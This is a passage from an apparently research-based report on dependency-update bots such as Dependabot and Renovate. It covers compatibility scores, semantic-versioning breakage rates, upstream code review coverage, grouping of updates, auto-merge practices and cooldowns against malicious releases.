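Only 3.4% of the Dependabot pull requests in He and colleagues' data, which run to February 2022, had a compatibility score. They also checked 20 npm packages with more than a million downloads a week and found no score for 98.5% of the possible version changes. When they asked Dependabot's maintainers why, the maintainers said the information was confidential.

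Rombaut and colleagues collected 618,045 score records, each for one pair of versions, and found that 83% had fewer than five candidates, too few for a score. Scores were more common for popular updates. For pull requests that could be matched to a record, the researchers give the share with enough candidates as 57% in one place and 83% in another. Both figures are far above 3.4%, partly because they exclude pull requests with no record.

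Scores are scarce partly because each pair of versions is scored separately. A library with 20 releases has 190 possible updates from an older version to a newer one (20 × 19 / 2), so even a widely used library may have too few users making each update. Rombaut and colleagues suggest pooling results for updates to the same new version. Combining old versions that differ only in their patch number would raise the share of records with at least five candidates from 17% to 39%, and combining different minor versions as well would raise it to 68%.

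When there is a score, developers are much less likely to merge an update if the score is low, as He and colleagues' figures show:

| Compatibility score | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 485,501 | 69.96% |
| Below 80% | 1,321 | 30.20% |
| 80% to under 90% | 1,605 | 67.48% |
| 90% to under 95% | 1,794 | 73.19% |
| 95% to under 100% | 2,228 | 84.43% |
| 100% | 10,303 | 80.30% |

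The correlation between the score for a version change and its merge rate was 0.37, which He and colleagues describe as weak. The correlation also doesn't show that developers look at the score. An update that breaks tests in other projects will often break tests in the developers' own project too, and they would then hesitate to merge it even if Dependabot displayed no score.

A project's history is a better guide than the score to whether developers will merge. Rombaut and colleagues trained a model to predict merges from the score alone. Given one merged and one unmerged pull request, it ranked the merged one higher 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A model based on the project's history with the bot, such as how many of the bot's pull requests developers had merged before, did so 76% of the time. The two models aren't strictly comparable, because the second covered only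 updates with too few candidates for a score.

A high score can be weak evidence that an update is safe, because it may be based on only a few projects. An update that would fail in one project out of five would still pass in the first five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and Dependabot would then display 100%. An update that passed in 99 out of 100 projects would score lower, at 99%, though the evidence for it is much stronger. Rombaut and colleagues calculated a 90% confidence interval for each score with at least five candidates. Half of the intervals extended more than 15 percentage points from the score. They recommend that bots display the interval too.

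Adding more projects to the score reduces this uncertainty but doesn't improve their tests. Suppose an update breaks 20 projects out of 100, and the tests catch half of the breakages. The score would be 90%, even though only 80% of the projects still work. Most displayed scores are already above 90%, so they do little to help developers tell a risky update from a safe one.

### Release notes

Release notes are the closest thing to a description of what changed in the dependency. Dependabot includes them when it can find them, but they were missing from 24.8% of the pull requests in He and colleagues' data. The notes that publishers do provide may not be useful. One survey respondent complained that npm maintainers "very often don't bother to write meaningful release notes", and added that developers shouldn't have to go through the changelogs of all their dependencies.

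Greenkeeper users disagreed about how much information they wanted. Some asked Mirhosseini and Parnin for changelog entries instead of raw commit messages, so they could judge the size of a change. Another user found the messages "too busy" and wanted only the package name, the version and the test result.

Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, studied npm updates that had broken another package and found a written record of the breaking change in 78.1% of cases. They counted issue reports and pull requests as well as changelogs, and users often write an issue report only after a release has broken something. Developers could therefore probably have learned about fewer than 78.1% of the breaking changes from the release notes before merging.

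### Version numbers

Under semantic versioning, a minor or patch release shouldn't break anything. Venturini and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 384 npm packages, with releases up to April 2020. For each release of a package, they installed the dependency versions that npm would have chosen at the time, ran the package's tests and investigated the failures by hand. Minor or patch updates had broken 11.7% of the packages at some point. About 44% of the breaking changes they found came in minor releases and another 44% in patch releases.

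The 11.7% covers a package's whole history, and the median package had nine direct dependencies, so the risk from any one update was much lower. The packages were also much more exposed to minor and patch releases than to major ones, because npm installs only the smaller releases automatically by default. The results therefore don't mean that a patch release is as risky as a major one. However, the study could find only the breakages that a package's tests detected.

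*Breaking Bad?* (2021) estimates how often library updates break projects on Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Depending on the dataset, 7.9% or 9.5% of the projects using a library would break if they moved to its next release. The share was highest for releases of libraries still in initial development, followed by major, minor and patch releases. The version number therefore helps developers judge the risk of an update, but it doesn't guarantee that the update is safe.

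Breaking changes are common, but many of them don't break the projects that use the library. *A Machine Learning Approach to Determine the Semantic Versioning Type* (2022) cites an earlier study of 22,000 Java packages, which found breaking changes in 30% of releases, including minor and patch releases. Most projects use only part of a library, so changes to other parts don't affect them. A developer who knows which parts the project uses can safely accept many updates that look dangerous in a changelog.

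Some breakages would be hard to foresee even for a developer who read all the code. Venturini and colleagues describe how a minor release of Terser, a JavaScript compressor, began wrapping some functions in an extra pair of parentheses. The output was still valid, but another package's tests compared it character by character and failed. In another case, a November 2015 release of a library changed the type of value one of its functions returned. The change caused no trouble until August 2018, when a different library began checking types more strictly, so someone reviewing the 2015 release would have had little reason to reject it.

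Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies and concluded that publishers violate semantic versioning so often that it fails to establish trust. They also found that existing tools are good at detecting changes to the form of a library's functions, such as a removed function or a renamed parameter, but poor at detecting changes in behavior. Developers most need help with changes in behavior, because changes in form often stop a program from compiling and so show up in CI anyway.

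Indirect dependencies were the largest single source of breakages in the review. Developers can't detect these from the version number in a pull request's title, because that number applies only to the library the bot set out to update.

### Did anyone review the code upstream?

A developer who merges an update without reading it may assume that someone who works on the library has already reviewed the change. Imtiaz and Williams tested this assumption with a program that traces each changed line in an update to the commit that introduced it. The program then checks for evidence that a second person was involved, such as a formal review on GitHub or a pull request that one person opened and another merged. An update's review coverage is the share of its changed lines that have such evidence.

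| Registry | Median lines changed | Median review coverage | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 25 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 61 | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 76 | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| PyPI (Python) | 77 | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| All four | 51 | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

Developers therefore can't assume that a second person has read the code, even in the most popular packages. The problem is worst in npm, which accounted for most Dependabot pull requests in He and colleagues' sample. Imtiaz and Williams observed that maintainers often review outsiders' contributions but not their own. Some packages have only one maintainer, who may have nobody else to review the code. Packages from organizations such as Google and Amazon Web Services were more likely to have every update fully reviewed, so trusting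 a particular publisher can be reasonable.

The method can both undercount and overcount reviewed code. It misses reviews outside GitHub, which seven of the 96 maintainers who answered a survey said had happened. It also can't trace generated files, so it can analyze only part of the code in many npm packages. But review coverage was still only 6.1% in npm updates where every file and line could be traced. The method overcounts because it treats a change as reviewed whenever a second person merges it, whether or not that person read it. Such merges account for 31.5% of the commits it classed as reviewed.

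### Update suspicion

These checks can miss a lot, so some reluctance to merge makes sense. Mirhosseini and Parnin took Greenkeeper's 24% build failure rate as evidence that developers' fear of breakage was justified, but the figure probably overstates the danger. In the later study of Greenkeeper's warnings, the update caused only 32% of the failures. At that rate, only about 8% of the updates would have broken a build. This is a rough estimate because the later study covered a different kind of update, but it is close to the estimates for Maven Central.

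Developers who are suspicious of an update sometimes settle for an earlier version instead of refusing to update. One developer told Mirhosseini and Parnin about moving Nodemailer, a library for sending email, from version 0.5 to 2.3. The new version no longer had built-in settings for services such as Gmail. The project didn't use email much, so the developer settled for version 0.7.1, the latest one that didn't cause the problem. This kept the project working but left a larger update for later.

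A bot could reduce suspicion by giving developers good evidence that an update is safe. Mirhosseini and Parnin propose warning developers when an update changes a function that their code uses but their tests don't cover, and tracking how often other projects have reverted the same update. The compatibility score was meant to provide such evidence, but it's too rarely available to help most developers.

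### Is a fast merge careless?

Merge times don't show what a developer read. The median of about four hours for a routine update includes the time before anyone opened the pull request, so a developer might have tested the update for hours or glanced at it for ten seconds. To find out what developers look at, researchers would have to watch them work, for example with screen recordings or eye tracking. Rombaut et al. instead used project records, and He et al. used project records and a survey.

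Maintainers disagree about whether merging a pull request means that someone checked it. Imtiaz and Williams counted a Dependabot pull request as reviewed if a person had merged it, but two of the maintainers they surveyed said these pull requests should count as unreviewed.

Merging quickly may be a sensible use of time. Suppose a project receives 1,000 updates, 50 of them harmful, and its tests catch 47% of the harmful ones. About 26 would get through. Reading every update for half an hour, the low end of Hejderup and Gousios's range, would take 500 hours. Even if the reader caught every problem, that would be about 19 hours for each harmful update the tests missed. If a typical problem takes an hour to notice and reverse, the team would do better to rely on its tests and fix what they miss.

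The figure of 50 harmful updates is an assumption, and the answer also depends on how much harm a bad update could do. A bad update to a code formatter that only developers use is a nuisance, but one in software that handles payments could do far more damage than the loss of 19 hours of work. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to catch a malicious release that otherwise works normally.

Some evidence also suggests carelessness. Developers merged 27% of the Greenkeeper pull requests that had no automatic build, though some may have run tests locally first. They also merged more than a quarter of the Dependabot pull requests that failed CI, and those failures were probably not all false alarms.

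Merging a routine update soon after the tests pass seems reasonable when the tests exercise the library and the team can easily reverse a mistake, but it's much harder to defend when the tests barely touch the library. Few developers will know how well their tests cover an update, because the CI result on a pull request doesn't normally show whether any test ran the code that changed. Hejderup and Gousios recommend that bots report this, so that developers can focus on reading the updates their tests can't check.

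## Does grouping updates into fewer pull requests help?

A grouped update is one pull request that updates several dependencies together. Grouping reduces the number of pull requests and usually the number of test runs. It also helps with packages that only work if they are updated together. The main drawback is that one failing update holds up the rest of the group. No published study appears to have compared grouped updates with single ones, so it's unclear whether grouping makes teams update sooner or break their projects less often.

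### Who asked for grouping

Greenkeeper opened a separate pull request for each update, but several of its users told Mirhosseini and Parnin that they would prefer one batch, which they could review more thoroughly. Dependabot users wanted grouping too. In a survey by He and colleagues, 84 respondents described the features they wanted from a dependency bot. Grouping was the most common request, with 29 respondents, ahead of support for more package managers (20) and auto-merge (19). Of the 27 projects that recorded why they had removed Dependabot, seven gave the lack of grouping as a reason.

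Some respondents wanted to group packages that share a version number, such as those of Babel, a JavaScript compiler. Each new version of Babel updates all of its packages, so a bot that treats them separately opens many pull requests at once. Respondents also wanted the bot to combine "safe" updates and leave "unsafe" ones separate for closer review.

### How the bots form groups

In Renovate, a team writes a rule that selects updates and gives them a group name. The bot then puts all updates with that name into one pull request. A rule can select updates by package name, dependency type, size of version change, or a combination of these. For example, Renovate's documentation shows how to group all minor and patch updates to development tools. Brodala writes in *Explain separateMajorMinor for package groups* that major updates get their own pull request even inside a group, unless the team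 changes a setting.

Renovate's recommended configuration groups known families of packages, along with a curated list of other related packages. Renovate's *guide to create/edit presets* tells contributors to add a family only for packages that must change together. Renovate has offered grouping since at least September 2021, when *Tips for Reducing Dependency Upgrade Toil with Renovate* (2021) recommended it.

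Dependabot couldn't group updates until June 2023, 16 months after He and colleagues' data end. The first version, a beta, grouped version updates by package name (GitHub, 2023). In August, GitHub added grouping by dependency type and by size of version change (*Grouped version updates for Dependabot are generally available*, 2023). Teams can combine these criteria. An example in GitHub's *A faster way to manage version updates with Dependabot* (2023) groups minor and patch updates to Angular, a framework for building websites, and has Dependabot ignore major ones.

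Security updates are grouped separately from version updates. GitHub's *Dependabot Grouped Security Updates Public Beta* (2023) announced the first version of this feature in December 2023. It had a single on/off switch. When the switch was on, Dependabot tried to put all the available security fixes for a package system into one pull request. In early March 2024, GitHub's *Group Configuration Options for Dependabot Security Updates* (2024) announced that security updates could be grouped by the same three criteria as version updates. The feature left beta on March 28, 2024, according to GitHub's *Dependabot grouped security updates generally available* (2024).

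GitHub later widened what a group can contain. In July 2025, it began allowing one pull request to cover several package systems, such as Docker, Terraform and Python's pip (GitHub's *Single pull request for Dependabot (multi-ecosystem support)*, 2025). In February 2026, it added grouping by dependency name across directories, for repositories that hold several services (GitHub's *Dependabot can group updates by dependency name across multiple directories*, 2026). With this grouping, updating the Python library `requests` in three services takes one pull request instead of three.

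### What grouping saves

Ten separate updates need at least ten test runs, and up to 55 if every merge means retesting the rest. A Stack Overflow user called Tobi calculated that five updates would need 19 runs, including those on the main branch after merging. Letting the bot open only one pull request at a time would reduce this to 10 runs, and combining the five updates would reduce it to 2. Limiting the bot to one open pull request therefore saves about half as many runs as grouping does, while keeping the updates separate.

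Grouping saves less time for developers who read each update. Maintainers of Gson, a Java library from Google, discussed this in *[Internal] Group Dependabot pull requests*. One pointed out that grouping wouldn't reduce the work of checking what the updates changed, only the work of handling the pull requests, which the maintainers had to merge one by one. The total time is roughly:

time = handling time × pull requests + reading time × updates

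Grouping reduces the time spent handling pull requests but not the time spent reading about each update, so it is most attractive to teams that merge whatever passes their tests. With assumed times of two minutes to handle a pull request and five to read about an update, a team that reads about every update would spend 70 minutes on ten single updates and 52 on a group of ten, a saving of about a quarter. A team that reads nothing and relies on its tests would go from 20 minutes to 2.

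A team may receive more updates after it starts grouping. By default, Dependabot limits a team to five open pull requests for version updates, but if a group counts as one pull request, those five can contain more than five updates. GitHub warns that a group matching every package may produce a very large pull request. Developers might skim it, or they might read it more carefully than they would ten separate ones, as the Greenkeeper users expected to. There seem to be no data on which is more common.

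Grouping has the clearest benefit for packages that depend on each other's versions, because it replaces several pull requests that fail with one that can work. A developer on Google's BigQuery library for Java, stephaniewang526, reported that updating three linked Google packages one at a time had broken the build, so the developer had to write a pull request updating all three. GitHub acknowledged that Dependabot's separate pull requests for such packages would always fail until somebody stepped in.

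### How often a group fails

Suppose each update has a probability *p* of passing the project's tests, and failures are independent. A group of *n* updates passes only if every update in it passes:

P(group passes) = *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 0.95, a group of ten updates passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With ten separate pull requests, an average of 9.5 updates would be ready to merge after the first test run. With one group, all ten are ready about 60% of the time and none are ready otherwise, for an average of about 6.

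The table shows how quickly a group's chance of passing falls with larger groups and riskier updates. The last column assumes that the team tests ten updates together and, if the group fails, tests each one separately. This takes 1 + 10 × (1 − *p*¹⁰) runs on average.

| Chance that each update passes | Group of 5 passes | Group of 10 passes | Group of 20 passes | Average test runs for a group of 10 |
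|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 5.0 |
| 92% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 6.7 |
| 76% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 10.4 |

The bottom row uses Greenkeeper's 24% failure rate. At that rate, a group of ten would almost always fail, and grouping would take slightly more test runs than testing each update once on its own. The 92% row uses the rough estimate that only 8% of updates would themselves have broken a build.

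In practice, failures aren't independent. If the CI system is broken, ten separate pull requests will all fail too, so grouping them does no extra harm. Because of shared causes like this, a group passes more often than the formula predicts, and the 76% row is probably too pessimistic. The formula also doesn't apply to packages that must change together, since each may fail alone but pass in a group.

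Blocking is more serious for security updates. If one of ten grouped fixes fails, the other nine vulnerabilities remain in the project until someone splits the group or resolves the failure. Teams can reduce this risk by grouping only patch updates or development tools, two of the options GitHub suggests for avoiding breaking changes.

### Finding the update that failed

A team can find a single culprit by repeatedly splitting the group in half. Suppose a group of eight fails because of update 6:

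1. The team tests updates 1 to 4. They pass, so the culprit is one of 5 to 8.
2. It tests updates 5 and 6. They fail, so the culprit is one of those two.
3. It tests update 5 alone. It passes, so the culprit is update 6.

Each run halves the number of updates that could have caused the failure, so searching a group of *n* updates takes about log₂ *n* runs, which is three for a group of eight and at most four for a group of ten. With the original run and a final test of the nine remaining updates, a failed group of ten needs at most six runs.

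The search takes longer if more than one update is at fault. If each update has a 95% chance of passing, this would happen in about 21% of failed groups of ten. The team would remove the first bad update, see the remaining group fail, and have to search again. Tests that fail at random can also lead the team to blame the wrong update.

Software companies use similar methods for their own code changes. SAP tests changes to its HANA database in batches, and its CI system automatically splits a failed batch to find the change that caused the failure. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) describes a variation that accounts for how likely each change is to be at fault. In the paper's test on 23 failed batches from SAP, this took fewer steps than repeatedly halving the batch in 18 cases and more in three. A team with a failed dependency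 group could apply this idea by testing the major updates first.

With dependency groups, people may have to do much of this work themselves. In a proposal to adopt Renovate groups, a contributor to Gitea, an open-source alternative to GitHub, warned that if an update in a group can't work, someone has to remove it from the pull request by hand or tell Renovate to ignore that version. The Gson maintainers were less worried because failures had been rare in their project, the cause would probably be obvious, and at worst they could apply the updates one at a time.

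Smaller groups are a compromise. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) cites research on ordinary code changes in which batches of two or four cut test runs by 44% to 50% in 85% of projects. Larger batches can save more test runs when they pass, but take more to find the faulty change when they fail. In the dependency example with a 95% pass rate, two groups of five need an average of 4.3 test runs if the team retests every update in a failed group, compared with 5.0 for one group of ten.

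### Separating safe updates from risky ones

The odds improve if a team groups only the updates that are likely to pass. Suppose eight of ten updates each have a 99% chance of passing, and the other two are major updates with a 79% chance. The average is still 95%, but the way the team arranges them makes a large difference:

| Arrangement | Pull requests | Average number of updates ready after the first test |
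|---|---|---|
| Ten single updates | 10 | 9.5 |
| One group of ten | 1 | 5.8 |
| Eight safer updates grouped, two major updates single | 3 | 9.0 |

The team can merge nearly as many updates with three pull requests as with ten. The group of eight passes 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and a failure in either major update no longer blocks it.

This is close to what many Renovate users do. *Tips for Reducing Dependency Upgrade Toil with Renovate* recommends grouping minor and patch updates because they "generally just work", and keeping major updates separate. It reports that a few grouped updates had to be fixed by hand, but most worked. One of Mend's commercial products is more selective, grouping only minor and patch updates with a high confidence rating into a single pull request.

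These methods depend on correctly predicting which updates are safe, and a group without major updates can still fail. He et al. suggest grouping updates that don't break CI checks. That would be a better test of safety, but the bot would have to test each update separately before combining them. Developers would get fewer pull requests, but the number of test runs would stay about the same or rise.

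### What real projects show

The GCToolkit case is the closest thing to a published before-and-after comparison, but GitHub gives figures only for the period before the change, when the project merged 61 Dependabot updates in 12 months. The new configuration should produce about one routine pull request a month for each of two package systems, or about 24 a year, which would be a drop of about 60%. Because the team switched to monthly checks at the same time, even a full year of new data couldn't show how much of the drop came from grouping.

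Research on Dependabot offers little evidence about grouping, because the largest datasets on routine updates, from Rombaut and colleagues and from He and colleagues, end before Dependabot could group updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* covers the settings of 1,462 popular repositories up to April 2026, but its research questions are about waiting periods, not grouping.

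Researchers could make the comparison with public data. They could identify grouped updates from Dependabot's titles, as in ecosyste.ms' *Bump the actions group with 2 updates* (2025), a pull request that a developer merged about two hours after it opened. The history of each project's configuration file would show when the team started grouping. They would need to get the outcomes from GitHub, since the Ecosyste.ms index is missing most recent merges.

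Researchers comparing grouped and single pull requests would also have to count updates rather than pull requests, because merge rates can differ even when a project ends up with the same versions. Suppose a project receives ten updates, one of which fails, and the team adopts the other nine. With single pull requests, the merge rate is 90%. With one grouped pull request, the rate is 100% if the team removes the failing update and merges the rest, or 0% if it closes the pull request and makes the nine updates by hand.

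A good comparison would measure the time from each release to its adoption and the share of updates that teams later reversed. It would also record test runs, developers' time, and how long working updates waited because another update in their group had failed. Ideally, researchers would assign projects at random to grouped or single updates and keep the check interval the same for both. Comparing projects before and after they adopt grouping would be less convincing, because a team that turns on grouping may change other settings to quiet the bot at the same time, as GCToolkit's team did.

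## When do teams let updates merge without a person?

Teams that let updates merge automatically usually limit this to minor and patch versions and rely on their tests to stop bad ones. Renovate has auto-merge built in. GitHub declined to build it into Dependabot, so its users set it up themselves. GitHub objects that a malicious release could spread without a maintainer checking it. The little evidence available suggests that many people who merge by hand would let such a release through too.

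### Auto-merge in Renovate

A team can turn on auto-merge in Renovate's configuration for all updates or only for those that match a rule. Renovate then waits for the tests to pass, makes sure the branch is up to date with the main code, and merges it. If a project has no tests, Renovate doesn't merge updates automatically unless the team configures it to ignore missing tests. By default, Renovate assigns no reviewers to these pull requests unless a check fails.

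Lockfile conflicts need less attention too, because Renovate rebases, retests and merges the waiting updates in turn. A team that schedules updates overnight can find them merged in the morning. Auto-merge saves developers' time but not CI time, because the tests run as often as they would if a person merged the updates one by one.

Teams can also let Renovate merge updates without a pull request. Renovate tests each update on a branch, merges it into the main branch if the tests pass, and opens a pull request only if they fail.

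The option also makes merge rates misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 updates pass their tests and merge without a pull request, and the team repairs and merges five of the ten that fail. The project has adopted 95 updates, but its history shows only ten pull requests and a merge rate of 50%.

### Auto-merge with Dependabot

Dependabot once had auto-merge too. In *Automatic Dependabot merges*, Arko (2022) remembers a checkbox that made the bot merge each pull request as soon as the tests passed. GitHub announced the end of the older app in *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* and said it would not support auto-merge "for the foreseeable future".

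Users now write a workflow, a script that GitHub runs when the bot opens a pull request. GitHub publishes examples that a team can combine:

1. The workflow confirms that Dependabot opened the pull request.
2. It looks up the dependency's name, whether the project uses it in production or only in development, and whether the update is major, minor or patch.
3. If the update fits the team's policy, the workflow approves the pull request.
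4. It turns on GitHub's own auto-merge feature for that pull request.
5. GitHub merges the pull request once it has all the approvals and passing checks that the project requires.

GitHub's auto-merge waits only for checks that the project has made mandatory, so a team that hasn't made its tests mandatory could merge an update that fails them. The workflow for the Ruby programming language has an extra step that waits for the main test runs to finish before merging.

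Changes at GitHub can also break these workflows. He et al. describe a new restriction on workflows triggered by Dependabot's pull requests, which could stop auto-merge from working in public repositories. It was the final problem that led several projects to drop the bot. In January 2026, GitHub retired the "@dependabot merge" comment, which developers used to have the bot merge a pull request, and told them to use GitHub's general merging features instead (GitHub, 2026).

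### When a bot supplies the approval

A project can require at least one approving review before merging a pull request. Dependabot and Renovate can't approve their own pull requests, so this rule would block auto-merge. Many teams get around it with a second bot. GitHub's example workflow approves Dependabot's pull request with a single command. Users of Mend's Renovate app can install two helper apps, renovate-approve and renovate-approve-2, which approve every Renovate pull request due to merge automatically. The second app is presumably for projects that require two reviews.

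The workflow's approval satisfies the review rule, so the project's history shows an approval even though nobody has read the change. The workflow has checked only facts such as the package's name and the size of the version change, not the new code. Counting approvals therefore overstates how much code people review.

GitHub also lets a project exempt Renovate from the review rule. Like a bot's approval, this adds no protection beyond the tests, but it leaves a clearer record. On some platforms, a project can require a named owner to approve any change to particular files, and this stricter rule can still block auto-merge.

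An account that can approve and merge pull requests is also a security risk. GOV.UK, the British government's website, runs *govuk-dependabot-merger*, a daily job that approves and merges Dependabot's pull requests in repositories that have opted in. *Limited team access to avoid privilege escalation* (2023) explains how a new developer who could edit the job's code might extract its access token and use it to merge malicious code into other GOV.UK repositories, so the team decided to limit access to the job.

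### What teams allow

GitHub's example workflow automatically merges only patch updates to one named dependency. Many teams automatically merge more than that. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* shows a workflow from the application generator JHipster that merges everything except major updates. Nais' *Dependabot with auto-merge*, a guide for users of a Norwegian government software platform, has the same rule but also allows major updates to GitHub Actions, the ready-made components that workflows use.

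Excluding major updates from automatic merging reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since most of the breaking changes that Venturini and colleagues found in npm packages came in minor and patch releases. Renovate's example of this policy also excludes packages below version 1.0.0, which semantic versioning allows to introduce breaking changes at any time.

Renovate's maintainers recommend auto-merge for any update that a developer would merge anyway, and advise against it when the developer wants to read the changelog or code first. They think the safest updates to automate are probably lockfile refreshes, which install the newest versions that the manifest already allows. They also recommend auto-merge for development tools such as test runners and code checkers. If a new version of a code checker finds problems in the project's code, the check fails and the update isn't merged until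 a person deals with it. They say a project should have good test coverage before it auto-merges updates to production dependencies.

The University of Cambridge's central software teams choose an automerge policy based on how much they trust their tests. The university's guide, *How to enable automerge with renovatebot*, describes a "gentle" level for teams with low confidence, which covers patch updates and lockfile refreshes, and a "moderate" level that adds minor updates. The moderate level has been the default since August 10, 2026, but teams can opt out. The guide's example of opting out gives minimal test coverage and no staging environment as the reasons.

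Some teams also limit when updates can merge. Cambridge's approval bot works only during the working day, Monday to Friday, so that someone is likely to be available to undo a bad update. GOV.UK's job doesn't run on weekends or bank holidays. In *RFC*, a discussion among developers at the Guardian newspaper, one participant suggested merging only between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., Monday to Thursday.

Rules for automatic merging can be too strict to be useful. GOV.UK's auto-merge job at first skipped any pull request that also changed an indirect dependency outside its approved list. According to *Ignore subdependencies* (2023), most of Dependabot's pull requests changed one, and the job merged only one pull request in its first three months. The team then dropped the rule, so an approved update can now bring in new versions of packages that nobody approved. By default, the job still merges only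 updates to GOV.UK's own packages, and each project has to opt in to outside ones.

Updates that don't qualify for auto-merge can also stop Dependabot from opening pull requests for others. *Manage dependencies with Dependabot*, from the GOV.UK developer manual, warns that a few such updates can fill the default limit of five open pull requests, and recommends a limit of at least ten.

Other teams want a person involved every time. The Ministry of Justice's *Reviewing and Merging Dependabot Pull Requests* tells developers to read the changelog and release notes, download the branch and run the full test suite locally before merging.

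A measure of risk could help a team decide which updates need review by a person. Renovate shows "merge confidence" badges, which He and colleagues describe as more informative than Dependabot's compatibility score. A team could auto-merge only the updates with a high rating. One of Mend's commercial products uses a similar rule to group updates. But He and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether Renovate's features work well in practice.

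### How common auto-merge is

In He and colleagues' data, which run to February 2022, third-party tools merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests, or about 12% of those that were merged. A few teams rely on auto-merge almost completely, and one survey respondent said "99.99% of PRs are merged automatically".

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* covers 1,462 popular repositories from July 2025 to April 2026. About 14% of them had used GitHub's own auto-merge feature on at least one Dependabot pull request. The true share with some form of auto-merge is higher, because the count misses tools that merge without using GitHub's feature. Comparing this figure with the earlier one can't show whether auto-merge has become more common, because this one counts repositories instead of pull requests, and a repository that used auto-merge once counts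 as much as one that uses it for every update.

Auto-merge also goes with faster merging, as Alfadel and colleagues' regression on security updates showed.

### Why GitHub left it out

In He and colleagues' survey, 19 of 84 respondents asked for auto-merge. Some of them knew it was risky, including one who called it "somewhat dangerous" but added that it "basically already happens when I merge such PRs". If a developer already merges every update that passes its tests, auto-merge only changes how long those updates wait.

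Larson, an engineering executive, considered auto-merge because many organizations struggle to apply security fixes promptly. In *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*, Larson reports that auto-merge works well for teams whose automatic checks can block a merge, but warns that teams without good checks shouldn't expect the same results.

According to He and colleagues, GitHub refused to offer auto-merge because malicious releases could spread without maintainers' supervision. In its 2021 announcement, GitHub recommended always verifying dependencies before merging them. It suggested third-party apps or workflows for teams that had already vetted their dependencies or used only internal ones. GitHub's refusal makes auto-merge harder to set up but doesn't prevent it, and GitHub publishes instructions for setting it up.

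GOV.UK draws the opposite conclusion from the same threat. According to its manual, the proposal behind its automatic updates explains why manual review is not enough to protect against a compromised dependency.

### Does a person catch what the tests miss?

Requiring a person to merge prevents harm only if that person stops harmful updates that have passed the tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 updates, about 26 harmful ones got past the tests. Suppose a person spends two minutes on each of the 976 updates that passed and stops one in ten of the harmful ones. This would take about 33 hours and stop two or three harmful updates, or one for every 12 to 13 hours of work. A person who merges whatever passes would stop none and still spend much of that time.

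A malicious release of axios, a popular JavaScript library, provided a real test on March 31, 2026. GitGuardian, a company that sells security software, searched public repositories for changes that adopted it. Dependabot proposed the first one five minutes after the release. Of the changes that were still available to examine, 154 were pull requests opened by bots:

| What happened to the pull request | Number |
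|---|---|
| A bot merged it | 50 |
| Another account merged it | 45 |
| Nobody merged it | 59 |

In JHipster, Dependabot opened the pull request 40 minutes after the malicious release, and the project's workflow merged it 16 minutes later. GitGuardian blames automation, but almost half of the merges came from accounts that weren't bots. People probably made most of these merges themselves, though some workflows merge with a developer's personal access token, and GitHub would then show the developer's name.

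If all 45 were people, they merged 43% of the 104 pull requests that bots hadn't already merged. In He and colleagues' data, about 35% of routine updates merged within roughly four hours. The samples are too different to compare closely, and GitGuardian doesn't give the time of each merge, but there is no sign that people were more reluctant to merge the malicious update than an ordinary one. The other 59 pull requests aren't evidence that people caught the problem, because many maintainers may not have looked at them before the news broke.

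These figures also can't be used to estimate how common auto-merge is. The malicious version was available only briefly, so projects that merge quickly are overrepresented.

Merging by hand may still protect a project because it is slow. GitHub says in *The case for a cooldown* that malicious versions of popular packages are usually caught within hours, so a developer who merges the next day will often have heard a warning. A bot can provide the same protection by waiting, and in 2026 GitHub made a short delay the default for Dependabot's version updates.

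For some updates, a check before merging comes too late because workflows can run the new code as soon as a bot opens a pull request. GitGuardian found this in another attack in March 2026, on a security scanning component called trivy-action. Bots proposed the malicious version, and some projects' CI systems ran it while testing the pull requests.

People can also be less strict than auto-merge. In Rombaut and colleagues' data, developers merged some pull requests by hand despite failing tests. An auto-merge rule that requires tests to pass would have held back all of these, whether the failure was a false alarm or a real problem.

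### Conditions for merging safely

He et al. argue that bots should offer the option to auto-merge updates once CI passes, but only for projects that have thorough automated code analysis, builds and tests, and whose developers believe these checks can detect incompatible updates. More generally, they say developers need to see the risks of an update clearly enough to know when to trust it.

Belief is a weak safeguard unless the team has measured how much of its dependencies the tests exercise.

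He and his colleagues want package registries such as npm and PyPI to be responsible for vetting new releases and quickly removing malicious ones, because individual developers usually lack the time and expertise to detect them.

A single check at the registry would protect every project that uses a package and save thousands of maintainers from repeating the same inspection. But it would protect projects that merge within an hour only if the registry finished the check before publishing the release. Removing a malicious release a few hours later would have been too late for JHipster.

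## Does a waiting period protect projects that merge quickly?

A waiting period, or cooldown, would have kept out most known malicious releases, because registries usually remove them within hours. It also protects teams that merge automatically, since the bot doesn't propose a release until other people have had days to examine it. It does little against malicious code that goes unnoticed for weeks, and it delays ordinary fixes. No published study appears to have measured whether projects with a cooldown adopt fewer malicious releases.

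### How a bad release spreads through ordinary updates

A compromised release is a new version of a legitimate package that contains malicious code, often because someone has taken over a maintainer's account. The registry distributes it like any other version. Some projects install it automatically because their version ranges allow it. Others get a bot pull request that looks the same as one for a bug fix.

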